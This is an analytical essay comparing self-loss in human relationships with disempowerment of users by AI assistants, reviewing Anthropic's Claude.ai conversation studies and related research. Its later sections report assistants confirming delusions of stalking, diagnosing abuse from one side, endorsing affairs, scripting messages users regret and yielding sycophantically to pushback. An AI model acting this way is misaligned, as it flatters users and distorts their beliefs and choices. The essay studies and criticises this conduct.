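The psychologist Dana Jack based her theory of self-silencing on a longitudinal study of clinically depressed women (Jack and Ali, extract published by Oxford University Press, 2010). Self-silencing means holding back thoughts, feelings and needs to keep a relationship safe. Women who do this have often absorbed the idea that a good woman is selfless, so they see their own wishes as selfish.

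In 1992 Jack and Diana Dill turned the theory into a questionnaire, the Silencing the Self Scale. In the copy hosted by UC San Diego, people rate 31 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for a total between 31 and 155. Some statements are about judging oneself by other people's standards, putting others' needs first, or keeping quiet to avoid conflict. The rest describe a "divided self" that is outwardly compliant but inwardly resentful. One is "Often I look happy on the outside, but inwardly I feel angry and rebellious." Another, about being in a close relationship, includes the words "I lose my sense of who I am", which are very close to the phrase Sharma and colleagues use.

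Jack and Dill gave the scale to 63 female college students, 140 women in shelters for battered women, and 270 women with young babies who had used cocaine during pregnancy. Their answers were consistent, and stable when they took the test again. In all three groups, women who silenced themselves more also had more symptoms of depression. Silencing oneself may cause depression, but depression may also lead people to silence themselves, because it makes them withdraw and think little of their own opinions.

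Jack wanted to explain why women become depressed more often than men, but in later research men scored as high as women or higher on the Silencing the Self Scale, as Lutz-Zois, Dixon and colleagues note. Their study of 247 students, *Gender Differences in the Construct Validity of the Silencing the Self Scale*, suggests one reason. Men's answers seemed partly to reflect a wish to avoid intimacy and protect their independence, which is nearly the opposite of what Jack had in mind. A high score therefore doesn't show on its own that someone has given up part of themselves for a partner.

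A woman who looks happy and feels furious still knows what she values but acts against it, so her case is closest to action distortion. The theory also allows for something worse. *The adaptation of Silencing the Self Scale for Women into Turkish* (2023) describes a gradual devaluation of one's own thoughts and beliefs, which may end in a loss of self. At that point the woman's value judgements have changed along with her behaviour. She is then harder to identify with a questionnaire because, like the deferential wife who is proud of her life, she has no hidden anger to report.

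Self-silencing also shows that the effect of advice depends on who gets it. Someone who has spent years hiding her anger to keep the peace may need to hear "put yourself first." Ana got the same advice, and it helped end her relationship with a partner who was only worried about money. An assistant that has heard one side of one quarrel can't easily tell these two women apart.

### Four kinds of change

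Relationships also add things to people. Mattingly, Lewandowski and McIntyre (2014), in *You make me a better/worse person*, sort the changes by whether a person gains or loses something, and whether that something is good or bad:

| | Good qualities | Bad qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Gained | Self-expansion | Self-adulteration |
| Lost | Self-contraction | Self-pruning |

Because of a new partner, someone might take up climbing (expansion), stop smoking (pruning), let his piano playing lapse (contraction) and pick up the partner's habit of being rude to waiters (adulteration). All four can happen in the same relationship. "Losing oneself" mostly means contraction, perhaps with some adulteration.

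*When "We" Changes "Me"* (McIntyre, Mattingly and Lewandowski, 2015) compared these changes with how people behave towards their partners. People who reported expansion or pruning were more willing to forgive, to make sacrifices and to respond constructively when a partner behaved badly. People who reported contraction or adulteration were less willing to do these things, and more likely to think about leaving, pay attention to alternative partners and seek revenge. McIntyre, Mattingly and colleagues (2020) then studied both members of couples. All four kinds of change were related to how people felt about their relationship, but only contraction and adulteration were related to how satisfied their partner was.

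These results are some evidence against the idea that people quietly lose themselves in relationships over decades. People who feel diminished by a relationship tend to think about leaving, and their partners tend to be less happy too, so either partner may notice that something is wrong. But the studies detect only the changes that people report, so someone who has been diminished without realising it will look the same as someone who hasn't changed.

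Open-ended questions have the same problem. In *Communication and Self-Expansion*, Dun asked 92 people, with an average age of 22, how a close friendship or romance had changed who they were. Of the changes they described, 52.3 per cent were new ways of relating to other people and 29.7 per cent were changes in how they understood themselves. People could report only the changes they had noticed and still remembered.

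The four categories also depend on who decides which qualities are good. In December, Ana would say that she had gained independence and lost her neediness, which would count as expansion and pruning. Back in January, she would have called the same changes contraction. The categories describe how a person sees a change when asked, so they can't show whether the person's standards have shifted.

### Partners as sculptors

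Other researchers judge change by the person's own ideals. *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self* (Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues, 1999) describes the Michelangelo phenomenon, in which a partner helps someone move closer to their "ideal self", the person they would like to become. The name comes from Michelangelo's idea that the figure is already in the stone and the sculptor only has to release it. A partner affirms someone's ideal self partly by seeing them as that person already, and partly by behaving in ways that bring those qualities out.

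Suppose Ana wants to be someone who can talk calmly about hard things. If her partner treats her that way and tells her about his extra shifts, she has a chance to respond calmly. If he expects her to explode and says nothing, she is left with a cancelled weekend and no explanation, and she behaves much as he feared. Either outcome can happen without him intending it.

In four studies, Drigotas and colleagues found strong associations between affirmation by a partner and movement towards the ideal self. *The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being* (2002) repeated the work with people who were dating, checked two months later whether they had broken up, and found strong links with personal well-being too. These are associations, and someone whose life is going well may simply take a kinder view of their partner.

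The ideal self is a more useful benchmark here than "good qualities" because it comes from the person. It is close to what Sharma and colleagues mean when they say that people should discover their own values. But a person's ideal can also change. If a partner or an assistant gradually persuades Ana that the ideal woman needs nobody, every later step away from other people will count as progress towards her ideal.

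In *The Part of Me That You Bring Out*, Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues (2009) found across four more studies that people brought out the best in each other when each already had some of the qualities the other aspired to. A shy man who would like to be bolder does well with a bold partner. Chatbots often adapt to the person the user already is. In their review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) describe systems that copy the user's style and even personality, becoming more extroverted for an extrovert. They compare such a chatbot to a mirror. A chatbot that mirrors Ana would resemble the person she is tonight, who may be different from the person she wants to be.

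### What people find out afterwards

Some effects of a relationship become visible only when it ends. Slotter, Gardner and Finkel (2010), in *Who am I without you?*, studied self-concept clarity, the feeling that one's identity is clear, coherent and stable over time. Couples share friends and activities, and each partner comes to see parts of the other as part of themselves. The researchers therefore expected a breakup to leave people less sure who they were, and found this in three studies that used different methods. Lower clarity also helped to explain how distressed people felt.

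In one part of a study described in North by Northwestern's *Breaking up is hard to do*, researchers read blogs by people going through breakups, career changes or nothing in particular. The article reports that those who had recently broken up used fewer distinct terms to describe themselves in their "About Me" sections.

The findings show that people come to depend on a relationship for part of their identity, whether the relationship is good or bad. They don't prove that the relationships had harmed anyone, since a person who loses a spouse after forty happy years may also wonder who they are now. But depending on a relationship in this way can make it harder to leave. PsyPost describes a study in which anxiously attached people were keener to get back together with an ex, partly because they had a weaker sense of who they were. Someone in that position might go back to a bad relationship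 to feel like themselves again.

The qualities people keep after a breakup depend partly on their own efforts. In *Me after you*, Slotter, Emery and Luchies (2014) expected people to keep the qualities they had worked to maintain, wherever those came from, and to drop any others that had come from the partner. If that holds for assistants, independence that Ana had worked at might last long after she stopped using one. Her effort would be some evidence that the trait had become hers, although people also work hard at things they were talked into.

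The best evidence that people can miss their own loss of self comes from research on divorce. *With or without you?* (2018) measured loss of self after a marital separation through self-reports and judges' ratings. The judges' ratings were related to psychological distress even after accounting for the self-reports, so the judges had picked up something the self-reports missed. That may have been a loss of self people hadn't noticed, or distressed people may sound lost. Either way, the finding is a reason not to rely on self-reports alone when studying marriages or the use of AI assistants.

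### When somebody wants control

The extreme case is coercive control, which the sociologist Evan Stark described in a 2007 book of that name. A controlling partner, usually a man in Stark's cases, might check a woman's phone, hold the bank card, decide what she wears, time her trips to the shops and make seeing her sister so unpleasant that she stops. Many of these acts look petty on their own, and some look like affection, but together they take away her freedom to run her own life. There may be little violence, or none for long periods. Stark argued that the law should treat the whole pattern as a crime against liberty instead of looking at one assault at a time.

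This resembles the compounding argument. Someone who examined the controlling partner's behaviour one act at a time would miss the harm, just as a reviewer could approve every answer Ana received. But small acts can add up in different ways. The controller wants the result and adjusts his behaviour to keep it. If the woman makes a new friend, he finds fault with the friend. In terms of the gap formula, he adds new distortions and tries to weaken whatever would correct them. His small acts have force because she fears what will happen if she refuses.

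People can gradually lose themselves in a relationship without anyone controlling them. A couple might move for the husband's job and see more of his friends because they live nearby, and the wife might drop her choir because it clashes with the children's swimming. Twenty years later she can hardly remember what she used to enjoy, although her husband never wanted that and would have driven her to choir if she had asked. One honest conversation might undo much of this, but the same conversation could be dangerous for a woman whose husband controls her.

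A controlled woman may understand her position, know what she values, and comply because she has correctly judged the danger. She has lost a great deal of power in Oberman's sense, but her beliefs and values may be intact, so she may fit the definition of situational disempowerment less well than the woman who drifted. She fits it better if the controller also convinces her that she is forgetful or unstable, because he is then distorting her beliefs about herself.

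Ana's year is much closer to drift than to coercive control, since her assistant does not punish her for ringing her sister. The idea of coercive control helps explain how trivial acts can add up to serious harm, but calling an assistant's influence a mild form of it would be misleading.

### Whether people are attached to chatbots

People stay in relationships that diminish them partly because they are attached to the other person. If users aren't attached to assistants in that way, part of the comparison fails.

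A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, started from strict definitions of attachment and addiction, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world and is upset by separation. Liking someone's company is not enough. Addiction involves losing control, letting the habit crowd out other things or carrying on despite real harm, so heavy use alone does not qualify.

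The reviewers found 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, two of them preprints, and concluded that these do not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. People's involvement varied widely and did not follow a single path from warm feelings to disorder. In one of the studies, 90 per cent of student users of the companion app Replika reported loneliness, and 90 per cent felt moderate to high support from the app.

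The review has its own weaknesses. The records of the original search were lost, so the team had to recheck its sources afterwards, and the review describes its set of sources as non-exhaustive. A failure to show attachment also doesn't show that there is none. *Human-AI attachment* takes the opposing view that some AI applications do evoke attachment behaviour like that between people. But other reviewers have similar doubts about the quality of the research. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated the evidence from 22 empirical studies of dependence on conversational AI and related matters as weaker in 16 and moderate in six.

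The word "addiction" is especially contested. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound category, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* finds competing definitions and no official diagnosis. But some users describe themselves this way. Neuroscience News reports on a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some felt anxious when they tried to stop, or said that their work, studies or relationships had suffered. These people clearly had a problem, but the study can't show how common it is, because the posts were chosen for mentioning addiction.

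The compounding argument doesn't require people to be attached to their assistants. Oberman's driver came to depend on the directions without feeling anything for them, and Ana could adopt an assistant's opinion of her partner simply because it sounded sensible. But fear of losing a loved one, which explains much about marriages, probably explains little about most people's use of assistants. Something else, such as habit or convenience, would have to keep them coming back.

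### Where an assistant is less dangerous than a partner

An assistant isn't jealous of Ana's friends and gains nothing if she gives them up, but the company behind it may gain from keeping her in conversation. Smith and colleagues report that Microsoft judged XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, by the number of conversational turns per session, which rose from five in its first generation to 23 in its sixth. A commercial interest in longer conversations could harm users, but it is very different from a husband reading his wife's messages.

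Leaving is also much easier. Ana shares no lease, children or savings with her assistant, and nobody will follow her if she leaves. Users of companion apps can find leaving harder. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some grieve when an update changes a companion's personality, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, describes Replika users who felt they had lost a lifeline. Some apps also send messages that make people feel guilty for deleting their accounts.

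It isn't clear how far such findings apply to general-purpose assistants. In research that Harvard's D3 summarises, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that the trouble begins when a person can't adapt to losing one particular AI, even if an equally capable one is available. If Ana lost her assistant, she would probably switch to another. But giving it up wouldn't bring her partner back, so being able to leave easily protects her mainly in the early months.

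A controlling partner can also forbid her to see people, whereas an assistant can only advise against it or take up time she would have spent with them. One survey of 496 chatbot users linked dependence on the chatbot with poorer communication in real life. Because participants were surveyed only once, the results don't show whether the chatbot isolated them or whether isolated people turned to it. Loneliness may come first, as it may have for the students on Replika.

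The pressure to please is also weaker with a chatbot. Several items on the Silencing the Self Scale are about hiding things to keep a partner's love. People have less reason to hide things from a chatbot, and in one experiment students worried less about the impression they were making on Replika than on another person. However, *Too human and not human enough* (2022), which analysed 582 Reddit posts about mental health and Replika, found users who felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to look after.

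### Where an assistant is more dangerous

An assistant is easy to confide in because it has no needs, but this also removes a source of correction. Smith and colleagues point out that chatbots make only superficial requests, so users never have to negotiate with them or give anything up. A partner gets tired of hearing about the manager and wants to talk about something else. If Ana becomes lonelier, more suspicious and harder to live with, a partner suffers for it and is likely to say so, while the assistant is not harmed.

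An assistant is always available, even when a partner is asleep, at work or doesn't want to talk, and that includes the hours when people make decisions they regret. In one survey, 19 Replika users spent an average of two to three hours a day on the app. But the novelty wears off. In a two-week study, new Replika users went from about 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day onwards, and two longer studies also found that interest declined. This makes decades with a companion app look unlikely for most people. It is less reassuring about general-purpose assistants, because people also use them for recipes, tax forms and work. Someone who already opens an assistant every day can mention a quarrel to it even after the novelty has gone.

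It is harder to say whether an assistant's memory protects people better or worse than a partner's. In 2025 Smith and colleagues described users who had to keep reminding a chatbot of their names, and expected such limits to disappear. Many assistants now store what users tell them, but that is mostly the user's version of events. Ana's partner remembers January differently from her. This can be maddening in an argument, but it is useful to someone whose standards are shifting, because he could tell her that she used to love having people round. But Ana's conversations with the assistant leave a complete written record, which no marriage does, so she could trace how her opinions had changed more easily than most people could after a divorce.

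The last difference from a marriage is scale. A bad husband can damage a few lives, while ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million users a week when Sharma and colleagues wrote. A slight tendency to recommend distance would reach all of them at once, even if it was too slight to matter in most homes. It could also affect both people in the same quarrel. Suppose that Ana's partner, hurt by her message, goes to stay with his brother and asks the same assistant about it. The assistant has only his side, and suggests that he protect himself from someone so cold. A mutual friend who heard both accounts would have noticed that they didn't match. The assistant keeps the two conversations separate, as it should for privacy, so it gives each of them a reason to stay away from the other.

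Scale helps with repair, however. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, for everybody. Nobody can do that with husbands.

### How much the comparison can prove

Research on couples shows that people give up parts of themselves for a relationship. Outside observers can sometimes see a loss that the person doesn't report, although the evidence for this is thinner and nobody has traced it over decades. These findings are a good answer to anyone who might object to Sharma and colleagues that adults don't lose touch with their own values without noticing.

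Research on couples can't show that assistants cause self-loss. Most of its findings are associations, and the best explanations for self-loss in marriage, such as fear of losing a partner or of what a partner will do, don't apply well to assistants. People also lost themselves in marriages long before assistants existed, and a few may now use one to work out how to tell a partner they're leaving. Researchers would have to show that self-loss is more common among users than among similar people who don't use an assistant, or that it grows with use.

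## What records of single conversations show

Sharma and colleagues studied a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They had only transcripts and could not question the users. To protect users' privacy, language models read all the transcripts, and the researchers saw only counts and summaries of groups of similar conversations.

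### How a model rated the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 per cent of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, one for each kind of disempowerment potential and each amplifying factor. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs that a distortion had occurred. Finally, it described what the user and the assistant had done, and software grouped similar descriptions into clusters. A model summarised each cluster, with illustrative quotations that are deliberately not verbatim.

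To check the model's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The two sets of ratings were identical 74 per cent of the time and within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. "Within one level" is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that wasn't severe.

A check on 50 conversations also can't establish how accurate the rates for severe cases are. The model rated about 1,140 conversations severe for reality distortion potential, roughly 1 per cent of those that passed the screen. If it gave that rating by mistake to 1 per cent of the conversations it read, mistakes could account for the entire figure, and a check on 50 could easily miss such a low error rate. The model may also have underrated some severe cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screen also discarded about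 12 per cent of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture and shouldn't be read as a precise measurement.

### How common the warning signs are

The approximate rates below come from the text and chart in Anthropic's announcement.

| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
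| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

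Severe reality distortion potential, at 0.076 per cent, is the most common of the three severe kinds. Action distortion potential is the most common kind at the two lower levels but the rarest at the severe level. The wording of the scale may explain its rarity there, because a severe rating requires someone to hand over many decisions in different areas of life, and few single conversations cover that much.

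Severe authority projection is more common than moderate, which is odd. Some of the severe cases are misclassified. The scale was meant to find users who submit to the assistant, but the model also flagged users who made the assistant call *them* "Master", sometimes in code comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. This assumes that other assistants and their users resemble Claude and its users, but the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between providers.

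The model detected moderate or severe potential of some kind much more often in some subjects than in others. The rate for conversations about relationships and lifestyle was about 8 per cent according to the paper, or about 9.5 per cent according to the chart in the announcement. Society and culture, and healthcare and wellness, came next at roughly 5 per cent each. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all conversations and had a rate below 1 per cent, so the average over all conversations is a poor guide to conversations like Ana's. Even so, the model detected at most mild potential in about nine out of ten relationship conversations.

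Disempowerment potential was also more common when the amplifying factors were more severe. This correlation is less informative than it seems, because one model rated both from the same text. A user who writes "I can't think for myself, tell me what to do" shows signs of both reliance and action distortion potential, so the two ratings would be correlated even if reliance had no effect on anyone's later decisions.

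### What people and assistants said to each other

In conversations with reality distortion potential, the assistant mostly validated what the user already believed or made far too precise claims about things nobody could know. These conversations were most often about what another person was thinking. In one cluster, users asked the assistant to interpret glances, emojis and the timing of texts, and it told them with certainty that the other person loved them. In the more alarming clusters, it treated technical glitches and workplace encounters as proof of organised stalking, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", or agreed with users who believed they were prophets.

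One cluster closely resembles Ana's case. Users described quarrels with their spouse, and the assistant diagnosed abuse or manipulation after hearing only one side. When users corrected it or expressed mixed feelings about their spouse, it typically told them they were minimising the abuse. That could be sound advice for a woman in danger, but with a user like Ana, the assistant treats her own second thoughts as further evidence against her partner.

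In most conversations with value judgement distortion potential, users asked for verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "is this manipulation?". The assistant judged someone's character or said what the user deserved, and sometimes divided the blame in percentages. In a cluster of conversations about affairs, it called spouses "emotionally dead" and described the affair as "choosing authenticity", without asking what the user thought about fidelity. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

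Action distortion potential usually took the form of a complete script. In one cluster, the assistant wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in each conversation, and specified which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Users sent the messages more or less unchanged and came back for the next one. They objected somewhat more often here than when they asked for moral verdicts, but still not often.

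The category also includes doubtful cases. In about 50 conversations, users had the assistant write whole news articles, mostly on military or political subjects, and asked for text that would evade AI detectors. This may be bad for readers, but the users seem to have got what they wanted, and nothing in the summary suggests that the articles misrepresented their values.

Most conversations with reality distortion potential escalated, as users built new claims on each one the assistant confirmed. This fits the finding by Mehta and colleagues that a chatbot is more likely to endorse a delusion if it has already done so once. Conversations with value judgement or action distortion potential mostly stayed stable, with users asking for another verdict on the same situation or another instruction for the next step. A substantial number of the action cases escalated too. However, a model judged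 whether conversations escalated from summaries of clusters, 132 of them for reality distortion, and gave every conversation in a cluster the same label, and nobody measured how a belief changed from one message to the next.

### Signs that a distortion took place

The model detected signs of actualised reality distortion in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent) and of actualised action distortion in about 270 (0.018 per cent). That is about one for every ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and one for every fifty with moderate or severe potential for action distortion.

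The two rates measure different things. A belief counted only if it was false or unfounded and the user either said something like "you've opened my eyes" or reported acting on it, so the count could include happy users. The signs of a distorted action often included regret. Users had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that the assistant wrote or coached them through, and came back saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had been blocked or rejected, or had made the conflict worse.

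Both rates are probably too low, because users may never report such things or may report them only in a later conversation. The count of false beliefs is also uncertain because the model doing the rating had no more information about the people involved than the assistant did. It can safely reject a claim that dead relatives are stalking someone, but in Ana's case it can't determine whether her partner is controlling, only that she had little reason to be sure.

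The model detected no actualised value judgement distortion in the December sample, but a separate analysis in the same paper, of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, reports how well users liked conversations with this distortion. Both can be true, since the samples are different and the rated one probably contains more extreme conversations. However, the researchers had tuned their tests for false beliefs and regretted actions on a handful of real examples from rated conversations, and they looked for a real example of value judgement distortion but couldn't find one. The ratings for this distortion therefore deserve very little weight, because they may come from conversations that an untested classifier flagged and no one confirmed.

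Unsurprisingly, values were the hardest to assess. On Christman's account, whether a value is Ana's own depends on how she would react if she knew how she came to hold it. A transcript of one evening shows neither how she came to hold it nor how she would react. Finding no cases is therefore almost no evidence that values don't change in this way, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that it is.

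### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. They ran the same ratings on about 43,000 conversations from each month, with fewer from the last. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actualised reality distortion rose to about 1 per cent in August 2025, then fell part of the way back.

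The sharpest rise came shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the new models probably don't explain all of it, because the increase took several months and a change in the model alone should have caused a more sudden one. Users also brought more personal subjects to Claude, but the rates rose within those subjects as well, so this shift can't fully explain the increase. Signs of vulnerability increased more than any other amplifying factor. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in an assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations.

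Better models could even have caused some of the increase by making fewer mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 400 they complain about broken code, and 50 others have disempowerment potential. If the next model halves the complaints, users rate only 800 conversations, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5 per cent to 6.25 per cent without any change in how the assistant treats people. The same could happen within a subject such as health, if users had fewer factual errors to complain about.

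Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes more flattering answers a less likely cause of the rise. Sharma and colleagues don't determine the cause. The rise is a good reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that assistants harmed the average user more at the end of 2025 than at the start.

### What users and preference models reward

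For each of the three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with signs of actualised reality distortion. Approval was well below average for conversations with signs of a distorted action, as one would expect if those signs include regret.

This finding supports the worry that training on quick ratings rewards the wrong behaviour, but the comparison has weaknesses. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker conversation. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Approval of all rated conversations rose from about 74 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 83 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period. Comparing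 flagged conversations with an average for the whole period would therefore exaggerate how well users rated them relative to other conversations from the same time.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending in a request that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from a model told to be decisive and validating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 ordinary replies to each conversation. The researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger subsets of the 32, which imitates training harder and harder on its scores.

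The share of disempowering replies barely changed. It would have risen if the preference model favoured disempowerment and fallen if the model guarded against it. Training on the model's scores would therefore neither cause nor prevent disempowering replies to these prompts.

The published examples also raise doubts about what the test counted as disempowering. In one, a user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to just decide for them. One reply tells them to eat something, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives almost the same advice but adds that the user knows their body and their work better than the assistant does. The researchers' grader marked only the first as disempowering, and the preference model scored the first higher. It's hard to see what the user loses by getting that reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge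 that their grader sometimes rated identical advice differently because of a phrase like "but you know best".

### People who ask for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked only at people who asked what they should do in their own lives, whereas the December sample included every kind of conversation. It filtered a million conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, which left about 639,000. About 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, were requests for guidance. Of those requests, 27 per cent were about health, 26 per cent about careers, 12 per cent about relationships and 11 per cent about personal finance.

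A model rated Claude as sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. On these figures, relationships made up an eighth of the requests and about a third of the sycophantic replies. A common fault was agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, as happened with Ana.

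These percentages aren't comparable with the 8 per cent for relationships in December. One study measured excessive agreement in requests for advice, and the other measured disempowerment potential in every conversation on the subject. A sycophantic reply can also be too mild to count as moderate disempowerment potential.

User pushback has almost opposite meanings in the two studies. In the December study, pushing back generally lowered a user's severity rating, as a sign that they were still thinking critically. In the guidance study, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations in which the user pushed back, and in 9 per cent of the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships. This contrast between the studies probably arises because people push back for different reasons. If Ana says "that seems unfair to him", she is correcting the assistant. But if it suggests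 that her partner may have had a good reason to cancel, and she replies with ten more examples of his selfishness, she is pressing it to agree with her, and it often gives in.

Anthropic used such patterns of pressure to write training examples for Claude Opus 4.7 and another new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It then had both models continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as their own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to the new examples. But the result suggests that the rates from December 2025, when most users were talking to Claude Sonnet 4.5, may already be out of date.

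The transcripts don't show what people did with the guidance, or whom they would have asked instead. In 22 per cent of cases, the user mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. Some said they were asking Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional, so their alternative to an imperfect answer may have been no answer at all.

### Asking for a verdict or for help in reaching one

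Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, distinguish between asking a model to answer a subjective personal question, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", and asking for help with working it out, such as what might make the criticism fair or unfair. People who ask the first kind of question treat the model as an oracle. In two public collections of conversations, more than 90 per cent of personal questions about what to believe or how to judge something were of this first kind. Questions about what to do or say were split about evenly between the two.

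The researchers also persuaded 52 people to donate their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each person's subjective personal questions, the odds of an oracle-style request rose by a factor of 1.4 a year. Someone who began by asking for answers half the time would ask for them about 58 per cent of the time a year later. But the share of all messages that were oracle-style requests stayed roughly flat, partly because people less often asked the AI to write personal messages for them. That share didn't change significantly in the larger of the public collections either, which covers about a year.

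Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they most often gave the model. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 planned to treat it less as an oracle. One wondered, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Because these reactions come from the users themselves, they are harder to dismiss as a researcher's disapproval. Still, 25 of the 52 thought they used AI about the right amount, and the participants were regular users willing to hand over their histories, so they may not be typical.

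Cheng and colleagues also had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled either as an AI or as a human. The partner was always a language model. Oracle-style requests made up 20 per cent of messages to the "AI" and 11 per cent of those to the "human". People may feel freer to demand an answer from a machine, although the model also behaved differently when playing a person.

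In another test, people chose between a reply that gave a verdict and one that left more of the judgement to the user. They picked the less directive reply 46 per cent of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53 per cent of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The 53 per cent figure is indistinguishable from chance, but the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. Developers who collect ratings could get different results by asking a different question.

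A person can ask for a verdict without being disempowered. Ana could ask whether her partner is manipulative, read the answer and decide that it's nonsense. The study only counts how often people ask, so it can't show how often they believe the reply.

### Directing the work and handing over the judgement

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring account. The Stanford University team analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. In 72 per cent, the person led and the AI assisted, while in 18 per cent the AI did the work with little or no human input. The AI worked alone or nearly alone in 59 per cent of requests for slide decks, but in only 5 per cent of conversations about personal medical guidance. People were less likely to use its output unchanged in more important tasks, with the share falling from 21 per cent of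 the least important to 13 per cent of the most important.

Anthropic ran the analysis on its own data, so the Stanford team's independence matters. Anthropic (2026) says its contracts let it review the findings only for accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and anything that could help people misuse Claude. It also warns that results depend on how researchers word their questions to the model that reads the conversations, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can check the originals. The Stanford team refined each question on only ten public conversations, until the model's answers matched the team's own on all ten.

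These findings mostly concern who directs a task, so they don't necessarily contradict the picture of users surrendering their judgement. Ana directed hers throughout: she chose the subject, asked whether her partner was manipulative and requested the message. She could count as leading the conversation even though she let the assistant decide what her partner was like.

The study's definition of high stakes also suits work better than private life. It depends on whether a task is reversible, who will see the result, and how much financial, legal or safety damage a mistake could do. Personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked near the bottom for stakes, just above academic coursework. A conversation that isn't meant to produce anything, such as one about whether to trust a partner, might not count as a task.

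Even so, the results are good evidence that most people don't accept whatever an assistant tells them. Shao and colleagues found that about half of conversations hit an obstacle, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and that users actively tried to fix it in 79 per cent of those. When users challenged the model's reasoning, the exchange usually ended productively. But an error in a spreadsheet is easier to notice than an error in a plausible theory about one's partner.

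### Between one conversation and the next

If Ana's year appeared in any of these samples, it would probably be as a single conversation, such as the one in June about her manager. The transcript would contain a postponed review and the assistant's suggestion that it might fit a familiar pattern, and the model rating it might reasonably label it mild. The transcript would not reveal that this suggestion began with a wrong guess about a man working extra shifts, or that the friends who might have questioned it were in another city.

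In terms of the gap formula, these studies give a rough idea of how often an assistant might add a new distortion. They provide almost no information about correction and feedback, which happen mostly between conversations. The rate of 0.076 per cent would be the same whether every affected user dropped the false belief by the next morning or none ever did. It would also be the same whether the conversations came from many people once each or from a few people repeatedly, so calculating a rate per person requires other data. The trend over 2025 doesn't help, because it compares different conversations each month without linking them to users.

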